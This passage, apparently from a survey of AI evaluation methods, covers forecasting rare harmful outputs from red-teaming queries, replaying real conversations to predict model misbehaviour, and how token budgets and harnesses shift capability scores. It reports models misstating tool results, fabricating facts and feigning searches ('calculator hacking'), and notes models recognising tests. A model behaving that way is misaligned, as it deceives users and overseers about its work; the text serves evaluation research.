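The original paper prints log n − b in this last formula, which appears to be a sign error because it doesn't follow from the previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses a plus sign.

The straight line is expected because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value in a big sample tends towards one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given level falls in a straight line as that level rises. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training. The straight line is therefore a reasonable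 guess, but it needs testing for each model and behaviour.

In an invented example with two points instead of ten, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01%. The scores are −2.626 and −2.220, so the score rises by 0.405 for each tenfold increase in queries. The line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Extending it gives:

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
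|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Averaging the elicitation probability along this line gives about 1.3 failures per million queries. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would show no failures about 99.9% of the time, yet the chance of at least one failure in a million queries would be about 73%. Over 90% of that risk comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, beyond the measured points. The forecast is also sensitive to the measurements. If the second measurement had been 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

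### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They randomly split the queries into small test sets and larger simulated deployments, then compared the forecast from each test set with the highest elicitation probability in its deployment. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they also used a log-normal method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

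Worst-query forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, made from test sets of up to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the outcome 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900. The line method underestimated the outcome in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

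The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 230 for the log-normal method. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average gap between forecast and outcome was still under two percentage points. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

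The advantage over the log-normal method was greater for the other two measures. Behaviour frequency forecasts missed by 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal method, and aggregate risk forecasts missed by 1.3, compared with 2.5.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse, because it sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, forecasts of the worst query's probability of success were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of three for simply taking the highest probability seen in the test. When a deployment query succeeded more than half the time but no test query had, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% in three cases out of four. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a developer, since it concerns failures that would look unlikely in an ordinary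 test.

Jones and colleagues also tested the method without an attacker. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a business writes for its assistant) and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The line had about half the log-normal method's error on single questions, but the two did about equally well on averages and similar summaries over ten questions. Multiple-choice answers may also poorly predict what a model does when it can act.

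### When the line misleads

These results came from favourable conditions, because each test set and its deployment were drawn from one pool of queries and so had the same distribution. A company that tests with last month's traffic has no guarantee of such a match, and one that tests with queries written by its own staff has even less reason to expect it. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect of a mismatch in a game where a model must not reveal a password. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough.

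A random sample from the right distribution can also fail if it misses a rare kind of query, and no method of extrapolation can fix this by itself. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of one prompt in a hundred million that makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them may carry no information about the dangerous kind.

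They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, by factors of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst. This test was harsher than the original, partly because those factors are worst cases. It also used only 44 test prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the test and can hardly count as its extreme tail.

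In a further analysis of WildChat prompts, larger test sets did not remove the problem. When the deployment was ten times the size of the test, forecasts of a similar harmful-word score were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. Because the direction of the error can change with the size of the test, a fixed safety margin won't correct it.

Fitting the line to only ten points adds random error and a slight bias. The highest score in a sample is on average rarer than estimated from its rank, which tilts the line so forecasts tend to be too high. This is consistent with the original experiments, where 34% of forecasts were underestimates, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased method. Schwarzer and Niekum warn against treating this tendency as a margin of safety, because its size varies with the model and the test. They suggest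 fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. On held-out toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared error to about a third while barely changing the model. However, training a model against a risk score can also lower the score without making the model safer.

Jones and colleagues assumed that users don't adapt. But real attackers share what works, as participants in the public prompt injection competition did, and each success shifts later queries towards more dangerous ones. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewrites of a request, with no attempt at an attack, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

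The method also needs checking on current systems. The original paper used models from 2024 and forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while going from a thousand queries to a billion spans six. Current models often reason at length before answering. The probability of a given answer then depends on the preceding reasoning, so it can no longer be computed with one pass over the answer. Angell and colleagues report that extreme-value forecasts built on their sampled estimates predicted both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. This is encouraging, but they too used fairly small open models.

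### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in service can avoid much of the guesswork about what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders count the same kinds of misbehaviour in the new model's real traffic. OpenAI says it has begun using the method in its pre-release safety reviews.

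This makes the forecast checkable, and the results for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 were mixed. The team registered forecasts before the release, then revised them afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Seven of the 20 categories show the range:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
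| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. Across all 20 categories, five forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, all of them underestimates.

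Overall, the replay forecast was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The forecast was closer in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on the team's main statistical measure. But it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful for those categories, though nobody knows before a release which ones they will be.

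Over three releases, there were 13 large changes in the rates of disallowed content. Replays predicted the direction of 12 of them, and OpenAI's older tests predicted 7. The older tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, so their failure rates are far above the rates in ordinary use. Replays were also less recognizable as tests. A detector classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all of the older tests.

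Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product, and much less to changes in what users asked. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the product. Copying the product accurately matters most for agents, because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. In tests on OpenAI's internal coding traffic, a second model imitated the tools' responses. It produced runs that an automated judge could not distinguish from real ones when it was given the original conversation, the matching code and other records.

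The agreement between forecast and outcome is limited evidence because the same graders produced both. If a grader systematically misses a type of harm, the two rates can match and both be wrong. The data also leave out business customers, API traffic, conversations with attachments and users who don't let their data be used to improve models. People planning serious misuse may well be over-represented among those users.

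Outside evaluators usually can't get recent private traffic, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic, and predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time. This makes the free dataset useful, at least for a rough ranking of common failures.

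Replays, like other tests, can easily miss failures that are rare relative to the number of conversations sampled. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The team audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of any new kind near 4 per million, but the team claims only to have ruled out new kinds that occur in more than about 29 per million conversations. This weaker claim is more realistic because it assumes that the audit reliably notices a new behaviour only after at least ten occurrences and allows for up to ten new kinds at once.

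Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Testers could also measure how likely each replayed conversation is to elicit a failure, then extrapolate to the tail of the distribution. Replayed conversations would resemble deployment much more closely than machine-written queries do. But neither approach would reveal failures that arise only when a new ability leads people to make requests they never made of the older model.

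## How the computing budget changes a capability score

The number of attempts doesn't specify how long each one may last. An agent can work on a hard task for hours, reading files, running commands and correcting its mistakes, so testers have to limit each attempt, usually with a token budget, a timeout or a maximum number of turns. A turn is one reply from the model, which often includes an action.

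### How a limit becomes a failure

When a run reaches its limit, the harness ends it and the scorer checks what the model has produced. If there is no correct answer yet, the run counts as a failure, just like a run in which the model submitted a wrong answer. Let T be the number of tokens a run would need to succeed, with T infinite if it never would. On a pass/fail task,

score at budget B = probability that T ≤ B

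Suppose a model would succeed in 80% of runs with unlimited tokens, but half of those successes take more than 2 million tokens. Under a 2-million-token budget it scores 40%, and readers can't tell from that score that two thirds of the failed runs would have succeeded with more tokens.

Timeouts and turn limits work the same way, but a score under a timeout also depends on how fast the company's servers respond, and a turn limit penalises a model that takes many small steps. Even two token budgets may not be comparable, because tests can weight tokens differently. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes a test that gave each run ten hours and 5 million tokens. Output tokens counted twice as much as new input tokens, and cached input tokens, which the model had already processed, counted a tenth as much. An agent that rereads 10 million cached tokens uses 1 million tokens of its budget under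 that rule, and 10 million if every token counts equally.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

The broadest evidence on budgets comes from AISI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew on 12 models and seven benchmarks. Their main experiment covered six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks:

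- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert-level questions from many fields
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software engineering problems
- HealthBench, which scores medical answers against criteria written by doctors

They used 12 FrontierMath problems and 86 to 100 tasks from each of the others. They also reused AISI's data on ten models from 71 short hacking exercises, and on five models from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

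The team changed three things about the usual tests. They raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run in the main experiment, while budgets in the older cyber data reached 50 and 100 million. They used context compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of a long record with a summary so it can keep working. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved, and in the other it was told whether the answer was correct. The team ran each model five times per task in each condition.

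The results take the form of a cumulative success curve. For run i, let sᵢ be the best score that any of its submissions earned, and κᵢ the number of tokens used when it first reached that score. The curve at t tokens, over N runs, is

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

The last factor is 1 if the run reached its best score within t tokens and 0 otherwise. On pass/fail tasks, S(t) is the share of runs that succeeded within t tokens. It cannot fall as t increases, because a run still counts as a success if the model finds the right answer and later abandons it.

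To judge whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

They call it a plateau if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points. The rule is so strict that a few runs can decide the result. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two successes gained in the last doubling are enough to count as continued growth, and one is enough on the 12 FrontierMath problems.

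The next table shows the average gain in score on each benchmark when the computing budget increases from the top of the typical published range to the largest budget tested. The final column gives this gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
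| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ± values probably describe the variation between models. They are nearly as large as the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, so some models gained far more than others. One FrontierMath problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain on that benchmark is about one and a half problems.

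McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little left to gain beyond typical budgets. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the Terminal-Bench gain is small mostly because the budget rose by only about a third. Relative to its size, that increase raised scores more than the one on Humanity's Last Exam did, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit on Terminal-Bench, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows 15 minutes. A separate AISI summary, *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million.

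On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores plateaued within the benchmark's usual 16,000 tokens, even though the cap was 625 times higher. A bigger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a medical answer can't be checked that way.

The reasons runs ended show how many failures were unfinished attempts. When models received feedback on Terminal-Bench, 34% of runs failed, and the budget ran out in 39% of those failures, even at 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, that share was about 1%. Most other failed runs ended because a second model judged that the agent had given the same answer at least three times in a row. This rule saves money, but it also cuts runs short, so a plateau in scores may partly reflect the rule.

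### Submitting again

Many benchmarks accept only one answer per run. Allowing more answers raised the success rate on all five benchmarks. From the first submission to the best level reached, the rate rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains overlap with those in the table because extra submissions also use tokens, so adding the two would count some gains twice. HealthBench gained a lot from resubmission and almost nothing from a larger budget, probably because three short answers captured 90% of the benefit.

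Correctness feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could otherwise have solved by elimination. But a model that is told "incorrect" after each answer can still try its plausible guesses one by one, and scores kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The other three benchmarks showed no statistically clear effect of feedback on eventual success.

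Without feedback, a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was right, even though the model could not tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not change on SWE-Bench Pro. Someone who takes the model's final answer should therefore expect lower success rates than most of the published curves show.

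### One long run or ten short ones

A user can also split the same number of tokens across several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of the budget each, and counted the ten as a success if at least one succeeded (pass@10).

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
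| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Splitting the budget across ten short runs gave much better results than one long run on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where starting over wastes little work. On the other three, each run first has to explore files or build up a calculation, and splitting helped only near the cap. On Terminal-Bench, ten runs overtook one between 5 and 10 million total tokens. The newest models gained least from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

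Running attempts in parallel can also save money if the user stops them all at the first success. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives an invented example in which an attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10% chance of finding one for $100, and a 10% chance of failing after spending $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time at an average cost of $20.80. With two parallel attempts, at least one succeeds 99% of the time and the average total cost is $9.92, because a quick proof from either one usually lets the user stop the other before it becomes expensive. The saving depends on being able to recognise a correct proof straight away.

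### Why newer models lose more to a fixed budget

Until late 2025, a larger computing budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security testing company Irregular, reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

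If a newer model gains more than an older one from each doubling of the token budget, a low cap hides more of the newer model's ability and makes progress between the two look smaller. McFadyen and colleagues tested for this pattern on six benchmarks. On three of them, the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, newer models tended to gain more per tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On the other three, the gain had little or no relation to a model's release date. Fixed budgets may therefore increasingly understate the ability of newer models, but this depends on the task.

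At the level of individual tasks, newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks in at least two runs and, on every benchmark except HealthBench, by solving those tasks more consistently. Their token use on tasks they could solve was lower on only four of the six benchmarks. A token cap is therefore likely to cut off attempts at the hard tasks that only the newest models can solve.

Caps also distort estimates of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI found that the compute an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to that time, though this varies a lot between tasks. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine the horizon. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon on its cyber tasks, at an 80% chance of success, rises from about 2 hours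 at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The fitted trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A forecast based on the smaller budget would have underestimated both the current horizon and its rate of growth.

If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with that harness. All ten models on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. AISI also describes continued progress over the budgets it tested, and expects more beyond 100 million. On The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with less than 30 million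 tokens.

A flat curve can also be misread, because models level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have levelled off because it reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. A better harness might raise either model's score.

Readers often can't tell whether a budget was large enough because the published sources omit it. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources on these benchmarks, including papers, system cards and leaderboards, and found no token budget in 42 of them.

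Larger budgets may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not reliably score higher on BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation. Two benchmarks are too few to show that this holds generally, but a single budget adjustment would clearly not suit both.

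### Expected cost per success

Expected cost per success combines the budget and the success rate in one figure. Suppose testers make N runs of one task, each costing C on average and succeeding with probability p. They spend N × C and can expect N × p successes, so

expected cost per success = (N × C) / (N × p) = C / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the same ratio for each model and problem, and treats it as infinite when the success rate is zero.

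Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives figures for a challenge in which a model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. The model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run, so the expected cost per success is 3.81/0.017, or about $224. The cost per run has to include failed runs. Successful runs cost only $2.87 because they stopped at the goal, and using that figure would understate the expected cost per success at $169. The $224 is an average, and an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of at least one success would have to plan for 175 runs, or about $667.

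Almost any criminal could afford $224 per success, so a success rate of 1.7% is less harmless than it sounds. In another of Irregular's challenges the success rate was higher, at 4.16%, but each success cost about $965 because an average run cost $40.18. Part of the difference in cost comes from the test itself, since the second challenge allowed 1,000 steps per run and the first only 100.

Testers can estimate a minimum cost per success even for a challenge that no run solved. By the 3/n rule, the success rate after n failed runs is probably at most 3/n, so a success probably costs at least a third of the money spent. If testers spend $10,000 on many runs without a success, a success probably costs more than about $3,300 in that setup.

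The budget for each run affects both C and p. With a very small budget, almost no runs succeed, so the cost per success is high. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult tasks. A cost-conscious attacker would probably choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, but testers who want to know whether the model can do a task at all should use a larger one.

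The formula applies to one task, or to tasks of equal difficulty. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows that when difficulty varies, retrying failures raises the average cost per completion. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, and each attempt costs c. One attempt at every task completes half of them, at 2c per completion. Retrying each failure once raises completion to 59%, but the cost per completion rises to about 2.5c because most of the remaining tasks are hard. In records of GPT-5 on 500 software tasks, allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average cost per completion from $0.70 to $1.32. The completions added by the fourth attempt cost about $10 each. A benchmark's average cost per completion can therefore greatly understate the cost of solving a hard task that the model has already failed.

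The formula also leaves out the cost of checking whether a run succeeded. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, adds about 28 cents per image for 20 seconds of human checking at $50 an hour. If a person paid the same wage had to spend ten minutes checking each of Irregular's encryption runs, the cost per success would rise from $224 to about $714.

Cost per success is a poor guide when failure has serious consequences. Irregular gives the example of a state-backed group attacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close off the route. The measure is also a poor guide for businesses that need a task to work every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 trials of each. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by cost per success, but second by cost per task that succeeded in all 20 trials.

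### Whether real users have such budgets

Cost is a weak reason to think that a test with 50 million tokens and confirmation of every correct answer is too generous to be informative about ordinary use. AISI spent about $10 on an average run at that limit and never more than $60. Many office workers wouldn't spend that on a routine question, but a company with a serious software problem would, and so would a criminal who expected to make thousands from a break-in.

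The objection to correctness feedback is stronger. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is realistic where an outside check exists, such as a program's tests or a formal proof. Attackers often have a check too, since they can usually see whether they have gained access. But someone asking a question like those in Humanity's Last Exam usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell the model when an attempt is wrong. For that person, the relevant curve is the one without feedback, which rose 8.3 points beyond the typical budget instead of 15.5. Even 8.3 points is too high if the person sees only the last submission.

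McFadyen and colleagues reply that testers should publish the whole curve of scores against budget. The upper end shows what a well-funded group could achieve, and the lower end shows what people with little money could, including those who would misuse the model. This largely resolves the objection to big budgets, because readers can find the score at the amount they would spend. It doesn't resolve the objection to feedback, which can raise the curve at any budget past the first submission. To address that, testers would need to publish separate curves with and without feedback, and ideally one that counts only the final answer.

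The lower end of the curve is also slightly unreliable, because testers usually get it by taking long runs and checking which had succeeded by an earlier point. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller token budget. A model told it had only 100,000 tokens might skip the exploration and submit a quick answer, and could then score higher than the curve suggests.

If the price of a token halves, every user can buy twice as many for the same money, and an attack that was too expensive one year may be affordable the next. Irregular therefore suggests reporting token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

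## How the harness and tools change a capability score

The harness largely determines what a model can remember, which tools it can use and what happens after a mistake, so it also affects how much a larger token budget helps. If a model loses its reasoning after every move, it will spend many of the extra tokens working out the same things again.

### What a harness does during a run

A model starts each request with only the text and saved data that come with it, so the harness must supply the record so far, including the result of the last action, with every call. Each part of this loop can turn a failure into a success.

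A harness can change a score by keeping or discarding the model's state between moves. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move because the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded its reasoning. When the harness kept the reasoning, Sol spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies. The benchmark compares the number of actions with a human baseline, so wasted moves lower the score.

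A long run also produces more text than a model can read at once. The official harness dropped the oldest messages, so Sol lost its early discoveries about the game. Compaction summarizes the oldest messages instead of dropping them. With both compaction and retained reasoning, Sol scored higher and wrote only about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI says summaries can also lose information, such as why an attempted fix failed. Its coding product Codex now has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search the earlier record.

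Tools let a model replace reasoning with computation or look up facts it doesn't know. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs for finding routes, combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

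A harness can help a model recover from errors. It can return the error message from a failed command so the model can fix the command, or have a second copy of the model check the work before it is submitted. If a harness stops at the first failed command, a typing mistake lowers the score just as a lack of ability would.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort in each. The Standard harness is a plain interface, while the Provider Adapter preserves reasoning and compacts long records.

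| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

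The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's best score at any effort. For Astra, that is 1.3 points above its score at maximum effort. The difference is small here, but picking the best of six results could overstate the ability of a model whose scores vary more.

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than its best score in the Standard harness. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so better handling of the record may account for much of the gain. ARC Prize's results don't separate the effects of the two features, so they can't confirm this. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, so a fixed budget would have covered more work there. Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter on the combinations of game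 and effort level that it solved in both harnesses.

OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In a footnote to its table, OpenAI says that the harness changes two settings to better match real use, and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. TNW confirms that any developer can use these features. ARC Prize accepted both scores as the best so far and called them meaningful progress, but said it was not claiming Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

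The 62.7% score is the one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while 99.9% is what a developer can get from Astra with OpenAI's features. Neither score measures how a rival model would do with similar features.

OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but there is some evidence that the model scores much higher in other harnesses. TNW reports that it cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia, and Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% with it. The Strands result is a vendor's own claim and may come from a different set of games, and a developer who has seen the games can build hints into a harness. Even so, these results are a reason not to attribute the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table to the models alone.

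### GPT-5.5 with tools and parallel computing

*Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares two scores on Humanity's Last Exam, 41.4% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro, and says that leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes Pro as the same underlying model with parallel test-time compute, meaning it uses extra computing to pursue several lines of work at once. The paper therefore attributes the 15.8-point gap to the system around the model.

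The gap has two causes, because the 41.4% is a score without tools and the 57.2% is a score with them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) gives all four combinations:

| Humanity's Last Exam | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% | 14.1 |
| Gain from parallel computing | 1.7 | 5.0 | |

Tools account for 10.8 of the 15.8 points if added before parallel computing and 14.1 if added after. Parallel computing adds only 1.7 points without tools but 5.0 with them, so the effect of each feature depends on whether the other is present. Comparing Pro with the ordinary model under the same tool condition gives a much smaller difference than the paper's example suggests.

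Web search can also inflate a score. The Decoder, reporting on Epoch AI's analysis of benchmarks, notes that an agent with web access may find the original dataset or pages that reprint parts of a problem. Some of the gain from tools could then come from finding published answers, which wouldn't help a user with a new question.

### Whether the score belongs to the model

The position paper argues that frontier reasoning scores come from assemblies of models, computing, tools and verifiers (programs that check answers), and that reports wrongly credit a single model. It draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking is something people do together with their tools and surroundings. It proposes a four-level hierarchy of inference complexity to describe how much machinery is used to produce an answer.

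Changing the software around a model can raise its score while the model stays the same. The size of the gain also depends on the model, because notes help only a model that can write good ones, and a code interpreter helps only a model that can program. The score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same harness can raise one model's score more than another's.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from security work. It estimates what the model adds by comparing the system's results with and without it. With a very small model, the harness accounted for nearly all of the system's success in finding a planted target. The paper also cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which one frontier model's pass rates varied roughly fourfold across harnesses. Results can therefore be misattributed with both weak and strong models. *Detecting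 Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes also separating the harness from the outside information an agent can consult, because a proof-checking program or a library of results can help a mathematical agent as much as better reasoning does.

How much of a score comes from the model itself also affects how long a risk assessment stays valid. In *Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out that much of AI governance assumes a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing and data used to train it. More computing during use, or a better harness, can raise those abilities after the developer has finished its tests. A company that tests a model only once, before release, could rely on an outdated figure a few months later, even if it never changes the model.

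### A controlled comparison of three harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.5 cases each involve one company's product. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three harnesses across five models, with hypotheses registered in advance. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. Starace used 53 tasks from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each task for every combination of model and harness.

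In the simplest harness, ReAct, one model alternates between thinking and acting. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model plays three roles. The planner divides up the task, the actor carries out the parts, and the rater reviews progress. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt.

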